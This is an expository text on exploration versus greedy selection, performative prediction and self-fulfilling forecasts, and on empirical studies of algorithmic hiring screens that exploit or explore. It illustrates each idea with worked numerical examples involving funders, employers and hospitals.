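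Experiments are fairly favourable to greedy selection. Bastani and colleagues cite tests on 524 public datasets, and greedy selection had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. They also propose a compromise called Greedy-First, which starts with greedy selection and regularly checks whether the cases recorded for each option are varied enough to give reliable estimates. If they aren't, it switches to an algorithm that deliberately explores. Greedy-First achieves log T regret without requiring the diversity condition, and it can often avoid deliberate exploration altogether.

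### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when greedy selection succeeds and when it fails. Its main result covers problems with a finite number of possible explanations, one of which is true. In these problems, success depends on whether learning the true payoff of a wrong choice is enough to reveal that it is wrong.

An employer who hires only the familiar kind of candidate may be unable to tell from those hires whether a new kind would do better. The familiar kind succeeds 30% of the time, and a million more hires would only confirm this. The new kind actually succeeds 40% of the time, but the employer would see the same results if it succeeded only 20% of the time. The 20% case is called a decoy. It matches the truth about the option the employer keeps choosing, but wrongly makes that option look best. If the employer knew that the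 two rates added up to 70%, there would be no decoy, because a familiar rate of 30% would imply a new rate of 40%.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is no decoy, the regret of greedy selection grows only with log T, however much data it starts with. If there is a decoy and greedy selection starts with one trial of each option, it has some chance of getting stuck on the decoy forever, so its expected regret grows linearly with T. The proof guarantees only a minimum for this chance, which can be tiny. The positive result is also limited, because almost any sensible rule would succeed on the problems where greedy selection does.

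Decoys exist in almost all cases of several standard problems in which candidates have no individual features. When candidates do have features, whether decoys exist depends on the model. If payoffs are a weighted sum of features and candidates vary enough, there are no decoys, which fits the earlier positive results. But there can be one if a candidate has a feature that none of the others share. Results from the other candidates then provide no evidence about that feature's weight, so a model that wrongly gives it a negative weight never gets the data to correct the error.

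Decoys are also the usual case if the selector assumes only that similar candidates have similar payoffs, as the lending researchers did when they narrowed the ranges for rejected borrowers. The researchers conclude that, to succeed, greedy selection seems to need both varied candidates and a formula simple enough that results from one candidate determine what to expect from very different ones. This puts unusual candidates at a disadvantage, because many modern predictive models are made flexible so that they don't have to fit one simple formula to everybody, and a flexible model may learn little about an unusual candidate from ordinary ones.

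### Applying the theory to institutions

In the basic bandit problem, the selector sees each result before making the next decision. Research funders often choose a batch of projects at once and may wait years for the results. Suppose a funder must fill 100 places, has plenty of projects of both kinds, and has seen one success in five from the new kind. Greedy selection would select none of the new kind. The upper confidence bound rule with a bonus of one standard error would select only the new kind, because its ranking doesn't change until results arrive. Thompson sampling, with a separate draw for each place, would select about 42 of the new kind. For large batches and long delays, Thompson sampling spreads the risk better unless the funder adjusts the upper confidence bound rule, for example by reducing the bonus after each choice without waiting for the result.

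Large batches can also help. If the employer had first tried 100 of the new kind instead of five, the chance of an estimate below 30% would have been only about 1.5%. The danger arises when an employer bases a long series of decisions on a small trial.

Many institutions make too few decisions to benefit from the long-run guarantees. Russo and colleagues contrast online adverts, which a company can test on a small share of its visitors, with a highway billboard that it changes once every few months. For 1,000 decisions, Slivkins's bonus after five trials is about 1.66, more than the whole range of possible success rates. If the new kind succeeded only 20% of the time, the bonus would take about 1,400 trials to become small enough to reject it in favour of one known to succeed 30% of the time, which is more trials than the institution has decisions. The institution would need a smaller bonus,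 and would have to accept some risk of settling on the wrong option. But getting stuck does less harm when few decisions remain. With ten to go, the employer in the example would lose one success on average.

Decision-makers may also have shorter horizons than the institution. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of selectors who each make a few decisions and then leave. They see all the earlier results and may explore, but only for their own benefit, and each trial takes a little effort. These small amounts of exploration don't add up, because once the record makes the better option look bad enough, trying it isn't worthwhile for anyone with only a few decisions to make. Regret is still linear for any fixed number of decisions per person, even if each selector cares only about their single best result, as a recruiter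 looking for one outstanding candidate might.

The 2023 paper by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues describes a partial remedy. Regret can stay low for the whole group if even a small share of selectors add a large enough bonus for uncertainty and everyone sees their results. An institution might therefore not need to change how everyone chooses.

Finally, success rates change. Suppose the new kind of applicant used to succeed 20% of the time, and the employer correctly gave up on it after 1,000 trials. Better training then raises the rate to 40%. With greedy selection, the employer would never discover this. Even if it started trying the new kind again, it would need about another 1,000 trials to bring the overall average up to 30%. Giving old results less weight would raise the average faster, but the employer would be less certain about every kind of applicant and would have to keep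 exploring as long as it kept hiring.

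## When being selected helps cause the success

In the basic bandit problem, choosing an option doesn't change its success rate. This holds for slot machines but not for films, because a studio that expects a hit books more cinemas and buys more advertising, both of which sell tickets. If the studio expects a flop, it spends less, which makes a flop more likely.

This problem would remain even if no outcomes were missing. A research funder could find out what became of every project it turned down and still draw the wrong conclusion, because it would learn only how those projects did without its support.

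In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast, and possibly more, matches the outcome it causes.

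*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. In its example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

### Stable models and optimal models

The framework starts from a *distribution map*, written D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) describes the data an institution would see if it used that model, including who applies and how they do. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data its own use produces:

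PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The loss, ℓ, is the penalty for a poor prediction. Because θ appears twice, an institution can reduce this risk in two ways. It can predict current conditions better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or change conditions to make them easier to predict, which they call steering.

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of the available models. A *performatively stable* model best fits the data its use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change them. An institution can check for stability with the data it already has, but to check for optimality it would need to know what would have happened under every other model.

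Suppose a funder gives more support to projects with higher forecasts, and the share that succeeds is 0.2 plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, 20% of projects succeed, so the retrained model forecasts 0.2. Then 30% succeed and the next forecast is 0.3, followed by 0.35. The forecasts approach 0.4 and would stay there, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

This stable forecast is not optimal. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), always forecasting 0.4 gives an average loss of 0.24. Always forecasting 0 gives a loss of only 0.20, even though 20% of the projects still succeed. The lower forecast reduces support, so fewer projects succeed, and results are easier to predict when successes are rare. The model that minimizes this loss therefore halves the number of successful projects. A funder that cares about success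 needs a loss that rewards it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions this option.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

The three quantities have the following meanings:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's numbers change by some distance, the data change by at most ε times that distance.
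- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the correction that training makes to the model.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum for how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A steep bowl has one clear bottom, and a small push doesn't move it far.

Changing the model shifts the data, which changes the best fit. The theorem's condition ensures that the best fit moves by less than the model did, so each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the last. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

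In the funder's case, ε is 0.5, and β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.5. The gap between the forecast and 0.4 therefore halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A funder that starts with a forecast of 1 also approaches 0.4, with forecasts of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 in the next three rounds, so the effect of a mistaken first forecast fades.

Feedback can still exaggerate real differences. Suppose another kind of project succeeds at a rate of 0.15 plus half the forecast. Its forecasts settle at 0.3, so a gap of five percentage points between the two kinds becomes ten.

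Convergence can also be slow. If success rose by 0.9 for each unit of forecast, more than a third of the original error would remain after ten rounds. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction ranges that should contain the true outcome a promised share of the time once retraining has settled. The data needed grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², where L is the strength of the response. That factor is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful ranges in every case.

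### A threshold with two stable forecasts

Now suppose the funder fully backs any kind of project with a forecast of at least 30%, and 40% of fully backed projects succeed. Projects with lower forecasts go ahead without full backing, and 20% of them succeed. The table compares this threshold with the gradual response.

| First forecast | Next three forecasts, gradual response | Next three forecasts, 30% threshold |
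|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20%, 30%, 35% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| 25% | 32.5%, 36.3%, 38.1% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| 35% | 37.5%, 38.8%, 39.4% | 40%, 40%, 40% |
| 100% | 70%, 55%, 47.5% | 40%, 40%, 40% |

Suppose two kinds of project are equally good. Because of luck in a small early sample, the first model forecasts a 35% success rate for one and 25% for the other. A year later, their actual success rates are 40% and 20%, and retraining keeps them there. If the early luck had favored the other kind, it would now have the higher success rate.

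The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because the success rate's sensitivity to the forecast has no limit. Raising the forecast from 29.9% to 30.1% raises the success rate by 20 points, which is 100 times the change in the forecast. For two forecasts closer to the threshold on either side, the ratio is larger still, so no value of ε is high enough. The forecasts settle after one round, but where they settle depends on where they started.

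A threshold can also prevent forecasts from settling. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Each retrained model then reverses the previous model's forecast, and no single forecast is stable. This could happen in a programme that gives very effective help only to people with poor forecasts.

Forecasts of 20% and 40% would both still be self-confirming if backing rose steadily from nothing at a forecast of 25% to the full amount at 35%, rather than jumping suddenly. Within that range, success would rise by two points for each point of forecast. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model of a restaurant that people prefer when others go there. Over a range of prices, the restaurant can be either busy or nearly empty, depending on its history.

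Mahrous and Di Pietro give a lending example in which a threshold does less harm. A bank adjusts its cut-off, and receiving a loan changes a borrower's chance of repaying by λ. If applicants' scores are spread out, a small change in the cut-off affects few people. The overall sensitivity is λ times the greatest concentration of applicants at any score. If λ is 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the sensitivity is 0.2. If the scores were spread evenly over a band one-tenth as wide, it would be 2. The funder's example is an extreme case because all projects of one kind have the same forecast, so they cross the threshold together.

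Thresholds are common, and most of the data-driven venture firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use them. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual assumption that predictions have only a weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice".

### Calibration and rejected candidates

A model is *calibrated* if its forecasts match observed success rates, so that about 20% of candidates given a 20% forecast succeed. Once the funder's forecasts have settled at 40% and 20%, they are perfectly calibrated, even when checked against every project the funder didn't back.

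But the 20% is the rejected kind's success rate without full backing. To choose well, the funder needs to know how often it would succeed with full backing. The records would look the same whether that rate was 10%, 40% or 60%, so good calibration is not evidence that the rejected kind is worse.

If the unfavoured kind of project would succeed 60% of the time when funded, a funder that backs 100 favoured projects a year gets 40 successes when it could have had 60. If the unfavoured kind would succeed 40% of the time, the funder loses no successes by always choosing the favoured kind, though the other applicants still lose their chance of support.

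Tests of how well a model ranks candidates have the same weakness. One standard measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. If the funder had fully backed both kinds of project, which are equally numerous, this figure would have been 50%, no better than guessing. Backing only one kind raises it to about 62%, so the model looks accurate because of a difference the funder created.

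*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit. Those patients die sooner, and the model still ranks patients well by survival.

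Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model's ranking accuracy can rise whether using it harms or helps patients. Their setting has two groups of patients, and doctors treated either everyone or no one before using the model. Suppose treatment helps everyone, and the hospital now gives it only to patients with good forecasts. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the model's accuracy improves because patients with poor forecasts lose treatment and do worse. Accuracy also improves if the hospital used to treat no one, because patients with good forecasts gain treatment and do better. The hospital can't tell which happened from accuracy after the change alone, so it also needs to know its earlier policy.

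The researchers also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it hasn't changed any outcomes. Continued calibration here means the model was useless for decisions, although medical researchers usually see it as reassuring.

Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can even be the least accurate possible. In one example, the true chance of success is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one percentage point below any higher forecast. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between a forecast of 50% and one very slightly higher gives almost perfect calibration, but the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, would reduce the error to 0.01.

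### How institutions influence success

Being selected can make success more likely. An employer may give its most promising recruits the best mentors and projects. A venture capital firm may put more money into a favoured start-up after a bad year that would have forced another company to close. Selection can also improve a candidate's reputation with other institutions. One firm's investment may encourage others to invest, and early grant winners may find later grants easier to get.

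The selected candidates may have been talented, but their outcomes depend on both their quality and the help they received. A model trained only on outcomes can't separate the two.

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's public schools used a system that estimated each student's chance of graduating on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports evidence from an earlier evaluation that the likelihood of graduation jumped for students whose scores fell below the cut-off for extra help. Students just above and just below a cut-off should otherwise be very similar, so a jump suggests that the prediction affected whether students graduated.

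This effect is the opposite of the funder's, because students with poor forecasts get help, which makes those forecasts less accurate. The cause is also uncertain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did. The example is evidence that predictions can change outcomes, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a film's revenue or a start-up's growth comes from being selected.

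### Applicants who adapt to the model

Applicants may also change their behaviour once they know how a model scores them. If job seekers learn that a screening model favours certain phrases, they will add those phrases to their résumés. Researchers call this problem *strategic classification*. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction, since the model affects the applications it receives.

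In the standard version, applicants change their features as long as the higher score is worth the cost. Mahrous and Di Pietro work through a case where the score is a weighted sum of features and the cost of a change is *c* times its squared size. Each applicant then raises a feature by its weight divided by 2*c*. For a feature with a weight of 1, this is half a unit if *c* is 1, but five units if *c* is 0.1. Résumé wording is easy to change, so it may shift a lot, while a university degree is hard to get and will shift much less.

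If adapting were equally easy for everyone, they would all gain the same number of points and keep the same ranking. The ranking changes when some people can adapt more easily, perhaps because they have friends at the company or can pay for coaching.

Some of these changes are real improvements; for example, an applicant may learn a skill because the model rewards it. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The purchase could improve the student's chance of university admission even if nobody reads the books.

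An institution can try to allow for gaming by raising its standards, but this can hurt honest applicants. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the optimal rules in the standard theory maximise *social burden*, a measure of the effort and expense qualified people must bear to be accepted. The theory also assumes that everyone adapts perfectly, and if even some applicants don't, there may be no stable model.

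Applicants can also make exploration harder by adapting to the model. A self-taught programmer might pay for a familiar certificate to get past it. If the employer hires this person, it learns less about self-taught programmers without certificates. Others may conclude that they have no chance and stop applying, so the employer gets neither applications nor outcomes from them. Even the worst-case method of Valdrighi and colleagues can't help with these people, because it relies on rejected applicants' forms.

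### Learning the effect of selection by experiment

More recent research often focuses on *outcome performativity*, in which a prediction affects a candidate's result but not their features. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) defines it to include predictions made by human experts as well as by models. A panel of experts can therefore create the same false evidence if its favourites get the best support.

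Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one way to measure a forecast's effect on success, which is to treat past forecasts as an extra input. An analyst predicts success from each candidate's features and the forecast they received, then estimates what would have happened with a different forecast. The institution must have recorded its forecasts, and similar candidates must have received different ones. Randomness in the forecasts can provide this variation, and so can a cut-off that separates nearly identical candidates. If the forecast is a smooth, fixed function of the features, the data may not be enough to separate the forecast's effect from that of the features.

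In the threshold example, every project of the rejected kind had a forecast below 30% and went without full backing, so past data can't show what full backing would do. The funder could find out by fully backing ten of them. If 40% of such projects succeed with full backing, there is about an 83% chance that at least three of the ten will succeed. A model that used only the trial's results would then forecast at least 30%, and the funder would keep backing projects of this kind. If the funder ran the trial without full backing, about 20% would succeed and it would wrongly conclude that its original forecast had been right.

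Researchers have also adapted bandit methods to search for performatively optimal models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that takes advantage of the fact that an institution sees all the data produced by a model, and not just the model's overall error. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The institution uses one model and collects the resulting data.
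2. It calculates how well each alternative model would have predicted those data.
3. It adds a margin for how much the data could change if it used the alternative instead. The margin is larger for models that differ more from the one in use.
4. It rules out any alternative that would be worse even in the best case, and tries one of those that remain.

The institution can therefore reject many poor models without using them. However, the margin depends on a known limit to the sensitivity, and a threshold can remove that limit. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that an optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one, because the search requires exploring the whole distribution map.

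Some of the newest results guarantee stability without limiting how predictions affect outcomes. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, Farina and Perdomo prove that an institution can achieve stability by choosing at random among the successive models produced by a suitable learning algorithm. Their later method, in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops*, requires trying far fewer models. The number needed to reduce the remaining error to δ is roughly proportional to log(1/δ), rather than to a power of 1/δ. This matters because, as they point out, even a large social media platform might be able to introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year.

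These methods stabilize forecasts that keep changing, but they don't help the funder, whose 20% forecast for the rejected kind is already stable. To learn whether that kind deserves full backing, the funder needs an experiment that measures how often it succeeds with backing, even if the experiment disturbs a stable model.

Experiments can mislead as well. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from it. In the worst case it considers, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A mentoring trial could have a milder version of this problem if the first few recruits received attention that the company couldn't give to everyone later.

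### When outcomes don't depend on selection

Morgenstern distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones, and predictions of natural events are only weakly self-fulfilling. Whether a molecule binds to its target in a given laboratory test depends on chemistry and the test conditions. A high score may lead a company to run the test, but it doesn't make the molecule bind. The company can still be misled because it has no results for the molecules it didn't test.

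Between these extremes, the result depends on how strongly selection affects outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the loss, every stable model lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one. So if selection affects outcomes only slightly and gradually, retraining should produce a model close to the best available, provided the institution sees all the outcomes. For the same molecule, the effect can grow as development continues, because its chance of becoming an approved drug also depends on whether the company pays for the trials.

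## Hiring: screening that predicts against screening that explores

Li and colleagues built two screening models, one that only exploits and one that also explores, and ran both on the Fortune 500 company's old applications to see whom each would have picked for interviews. The final version of their paper came out in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

### Two models, one set of applications

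Li and colleagues started with 258,527 applications and removed campus recruiting, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings, which left 88,666. They trained both models on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then tested them on the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. Recruiters had interviewed 2,275 of those applicants, and each model had to choose the same number.

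The supervised model is so called because it learns from past cases with known outcomes. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It uses 106 features, including degrees, past employers, referrals, race and gender, to estimate the chance that the company would hire an applicant it interviewed. The model isn't very accurate. It ranks an interviewee the company hired above one it didn't hire only 64% of the time.

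The researchers left people who never had an interview out of the training data. Many commercial models count them as failures instead.

The exploring model starts from the same estimate and adds a bonus for unfamiliarity, following the upper confidence bound rule:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x lists the applicant's features, x̄ gives the average of each feature, and V measures how much the features have varied in the training data. The bonus is large for an applicant who differs from the average in ways that past interviewees rarely did.

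Suppose the model's only feature is whether someone went to a community college, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees did. An applicant from a community college gets a bonus of 27 percentage points, and anyone else gets 1.4. After 50 more interviews with community college applicants, their bonus falls to about 19 points. It falls whether or not those applicants do well, because it depends only on how many similar cases are in the model's data.

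Both models worked through the applications in rounds of 100 and retrained after each round. But the files held outcomes only for people whom recruiters had interviewed, so a model could learn only from applicants that both it and the recruiters chose. Li and colleagues give the example of an exploring model that selects 50 theatre majors when recruiters interviewed only five. The model learns from only those five, so it stays more uncertain about theatre majors than it would in real use and gives them larger bonuses in the next round. The study may therefore exaggerate how much the model would explore in practice.

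### Whom the models chose

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The table shows their share of those selected for interview, and the estimated share of everyone selected whom the company would have hired.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
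| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with a quota | about 19% | about 10% |

Compared with the recruiters, the supervised model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Both models picked a larger share of women than the recruiters did (41% for the supervised model and 38% for the exploring model, compared with 34%), so a model without exploration doesn't necessarily narrow the search in every respect.

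The exploring model had no instruction to favour any group, and the average bonus for Black and Hispanic applicants was only slightly larger than for others. Hiding demographics raised the Asian share of interviews from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so removing that common trait from the model's inputs made their less common jobs and degrees stand out. Which applicants a model explores therefore depends on what the employer records.

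The quota did badly, probably because it was rigid. It required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee in every round of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong that round's applicants were, whereas the exploring model could select several in one round and none in the next. A quota over a longer period might have done better.

### Estimating outcomes for people nobody interviewed

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because recruiters had rejected many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

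They first looked only at applicants who got interviews. To compare the models with recruiters, they trained another model to predict whom recruiters would choose, and used its scores as a stand-in for the recruiters' preferences. They then compared the top quarter, half and three-quarters of each ranking. Depending on the cutoff, the company had hired 17% to 19% of the people whom only the supervised model favoured, and 5% to 7% of those whom only the recruiters' ranking favoured. The exploring model did about as well as the supervised one. This comparison leaves out applicants who weren't interviewed, so recruiters might still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones.

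The second method covers everyone a model selected, using interviewed applicants to represent similar ones who were rejected. If recruiters interview 2% of one kind of applicant and 10% of another, each interviewee of the first kind represents 50 applicants and each of the second kind represents ten. The 32% and 27% in the table come from this method. It assumes that the data include everything important that recruiters saw, which is plausible here because recruiters worked from standardised forms and never met the applicants.

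The researchers could also test that assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden talent, the strict ones should have picked stronger interviewees, but they didn't.

The third method uses borderline applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their résumé. The company hired 8.5% of those whom the exploring model scored in its top half and 6.3% of those in the bottom half. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are small compared with their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

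The models outperform the recruiters under all three methods, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing. The size of the effect is less certain because the near-tripling of the hiring rate depends on the second method. That method is weakest for the most unusual applicants, since a handful of interviewees must represent many people.

### Did the exploring model learn anything?

Over the whole period, the supervised model had a higher estimated hiring rate than the exploring model. In theory, the company would make up for the exploring model's lower rate by making better choices later. Li and colleagues found that the supervised model's rate seemed to decline over the 16 months while the exploring model's held steady, and that the two were about equal by the end. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers say they saw no evidence that either model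 learned during the period. The real data therefore show that the bonus widened the search and modestly lowered the hiring rate, but not that the company would have learned enough to make up for the difference.

To test learning, the researchers ran a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed, while all other applicants stayed the same. They then had each model, as it stood at different points in 2018, score the same group of people who had applied in early 2019.

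The exploring model soon selected more Black applicants. At first this was because of the bonus, since its estimates of their chances were still low. As successful interviews accumulated, the estimates rose too, and by the end it selected almost nobody else. The supervised model learned the same thing much more slowly, presumably because it still selected a few Black applicants on the strength of their other features and could learn from their results. The exploring model's advantage was largest when the supervised model rarely chose the improving group. In simulations where a minority group became weaker, the exploring model sharply cut the number it selected, which a fixed quota would not do.

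A change this extreme is unlikely in practice, so the simulation shows how the models learn rather than how much an employer would gain.

Both models predict hiring rather than performance, and the managers who interview applicants may be biased, so applicants who score higher may not be better employees. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings. Among the employees with usable data, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating. The exploring model's scores had no clear relationship with top ratings but a positive one with promotion. These results are only weak evidence that the models weren't just finding people who interview well.

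### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model on live applicants for software engineering jobs at a large company. The company trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications, with no exploration bonus. The model used the crude label that Li and colleagues avoided, which counted applicants as successes if they got an offer and as failures otherwise, even if they were never interviewed. On the reasoning so far, it should have copied the recruiters' habits.

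The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Applicants whom the model approved but recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than those whom both approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by lines of code added and deleted. This is a rough measure, since good programmers sometimes write less code, but the company didn't reward employees for it, so they had little reason to inflate it.

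The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and applicants with no referral or previous experience. Cowgill attributes the productivity gains to these unconventional hires.

More recent field experiments also favour models over recruiters. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted who would find work substantially better than recruiters did. Such tracking can show what happened to applicants an employer rejected, though those outcomes depend on other employers' choices. In a 2024 experiment by Avery and co-authors, showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap in their assessments, and women were more likely to complete their applications when they expected an AI to assess them. Neither experiment compared a model that explores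 with one that doesn't.

### Exploration by accident

A model trained on recruiters' decisions chose people the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. They tended to reject unconventional applicants, but a recruiter in a good mood or with unusual tastes sometimes let one through to an interview. Those interviews worked like small experiments, and the model learned from the results even though the recruiters didn't.

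A simple version of Cowgill's model shows how much inconsistency this takes. Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose whether to interview a familiar applicant, who would pass 30% of the time, or an unconventional one, who would pass 60% of the time. The screening algorithm learns how often each kind of applicant gets an offer, counting people without an interview as failures, and then always picks the kind with the higher rate.

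| How often recruiters pick the unconventional applicant | Model's score, familiar | Model's score, unconventional | Interviews passed under recruiters | Interviews passed under the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18% | 24% | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 24% | 12% | 36% | 30% |
| Never | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, the recruiters are biased but erratic, and the model corrects their bias. In the second, they are more consistent, and the model makes things worse because it removes the good choices they occasionally made by accident. The tipping point is an inconsistency of one-third. If the familiar applicant's chance of passing were only 10%, it would be about 14%, so the model can correct worse errors even when recruiters are less inconsistent.

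A better label would help a lot. If the model learned only from applicants who had an interview, as in Li and colleagues' study, its data for the second row would show pass rates of 30% and 60%, and it would choose correctly, given enough cases. But no label would help in the last row, because no unconventional applicant ever had an interview.

Employers can be misled if they judge a model by how well it predicts their past decisions. Consistent recruiters are easy to predict, so a model trained on their decisions will do well on this measure but have little chance to improve on them. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, adds that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

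Cowgill reports that the gains in the field experiment were strongest for applicants whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, this result appears only in the introduction to the March 2020 draft, and the draft's section on the role of noise is blank. The theory is plausible, but the evidence that inconsistency caused the gains is much weaker than the evidence that the gains occurred.

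### After the model takes over

Suppose the company in the first row hands all its screening to the model, which picks the unconventional applicant every time. Pass rates rise from 42% to 60%. But the company no longer interviews familiar applicants, so if their pass rate later rose to 70%, it wouldn't find out. The model's success depended on variation in the old records, which the new records lack. Cowgill gives the same warning and notes that continued experimentation is especially valuable when conditions change.

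The same variation among recruiters made it possible to evaluate the models at the Fortune 500 company. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency interviewed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Li and colleagues could estimate how rejected applicants would have done because every kind of applicant the models chose had some chance of getting past a recruiter. If a single model with a strict cut-off screened applicants for a few years, nobody could repeat the study with the company's files from those years.

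Keeping recruiters involved may not preserve much of this variation. Cowgill's recruiters agreed with the model's decision to interview in 60% of cases when they judged applicants independently, and in 85% when they knew what the model had chosen, although nobody had told them how it worked or how accurate it was. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with the help of simulated AI models, and similarly concluded that biased recommendations limit people's independence.

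In Cowgill's field experiment, recruiters still handled every candidate the model had not approved and half of those it had approved. The experiment therefore shows only the first-round benefit of adding a model to a human process. It doesn't show what would happen if the model replaced recruiters and then trained on its own choices for several years.

Inconsistent recruiters are still not a good way to explore, because an applicant's chances can depend on who reads their résumé. An exploration bonus, where the law allows one, is also better targeted than recruiters' inconsistency.

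### Employers without prejudice

Accidental exploration can also come from variety among the applicants. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how easily this can fail when one group is much smaller than another. In the paper's model, employers take turns hiring one worker each, and everyone can see how all the previous hires turned out. The employers have no prejudice and want the most skilled worker. Two groups of workers are equally skilled, but the employers don't know this. They estimate a separate formula for predicting skill in each group because the same recommendation letter, for example, may mean different things for different groups.

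If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the formula for that group will underrate everyone in it. Whether employers recover from this mistake depends on how many majority applicants each minority applicant competes with. Suppose a minority applicant outscores only one majority applicant in ten. Against one majority applicant, the minority applicant gets the job 10% of the time, and each such hire helps correct the formula. Against two, the chance is 1%, and against ten it is one in ten billion.

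Komiyama and Noda prove that with one applicant from each group per job, total regret over N hires grows only in proportion to about √N, so employers eventually learn to treat the groups equally. They also prove that with one minority applicant and more than log₂ N majority applicants per job, there is a substantial chance that no employer ever hires from the minority again, and regret grows almost in proportion to N. The imbalance needn't be large, since log₂ N is about 10 for 1,000 hires and 20 for a million. The earlier proofs that varied candidates can make greedy selection safe did not cover this kind of imbalance.

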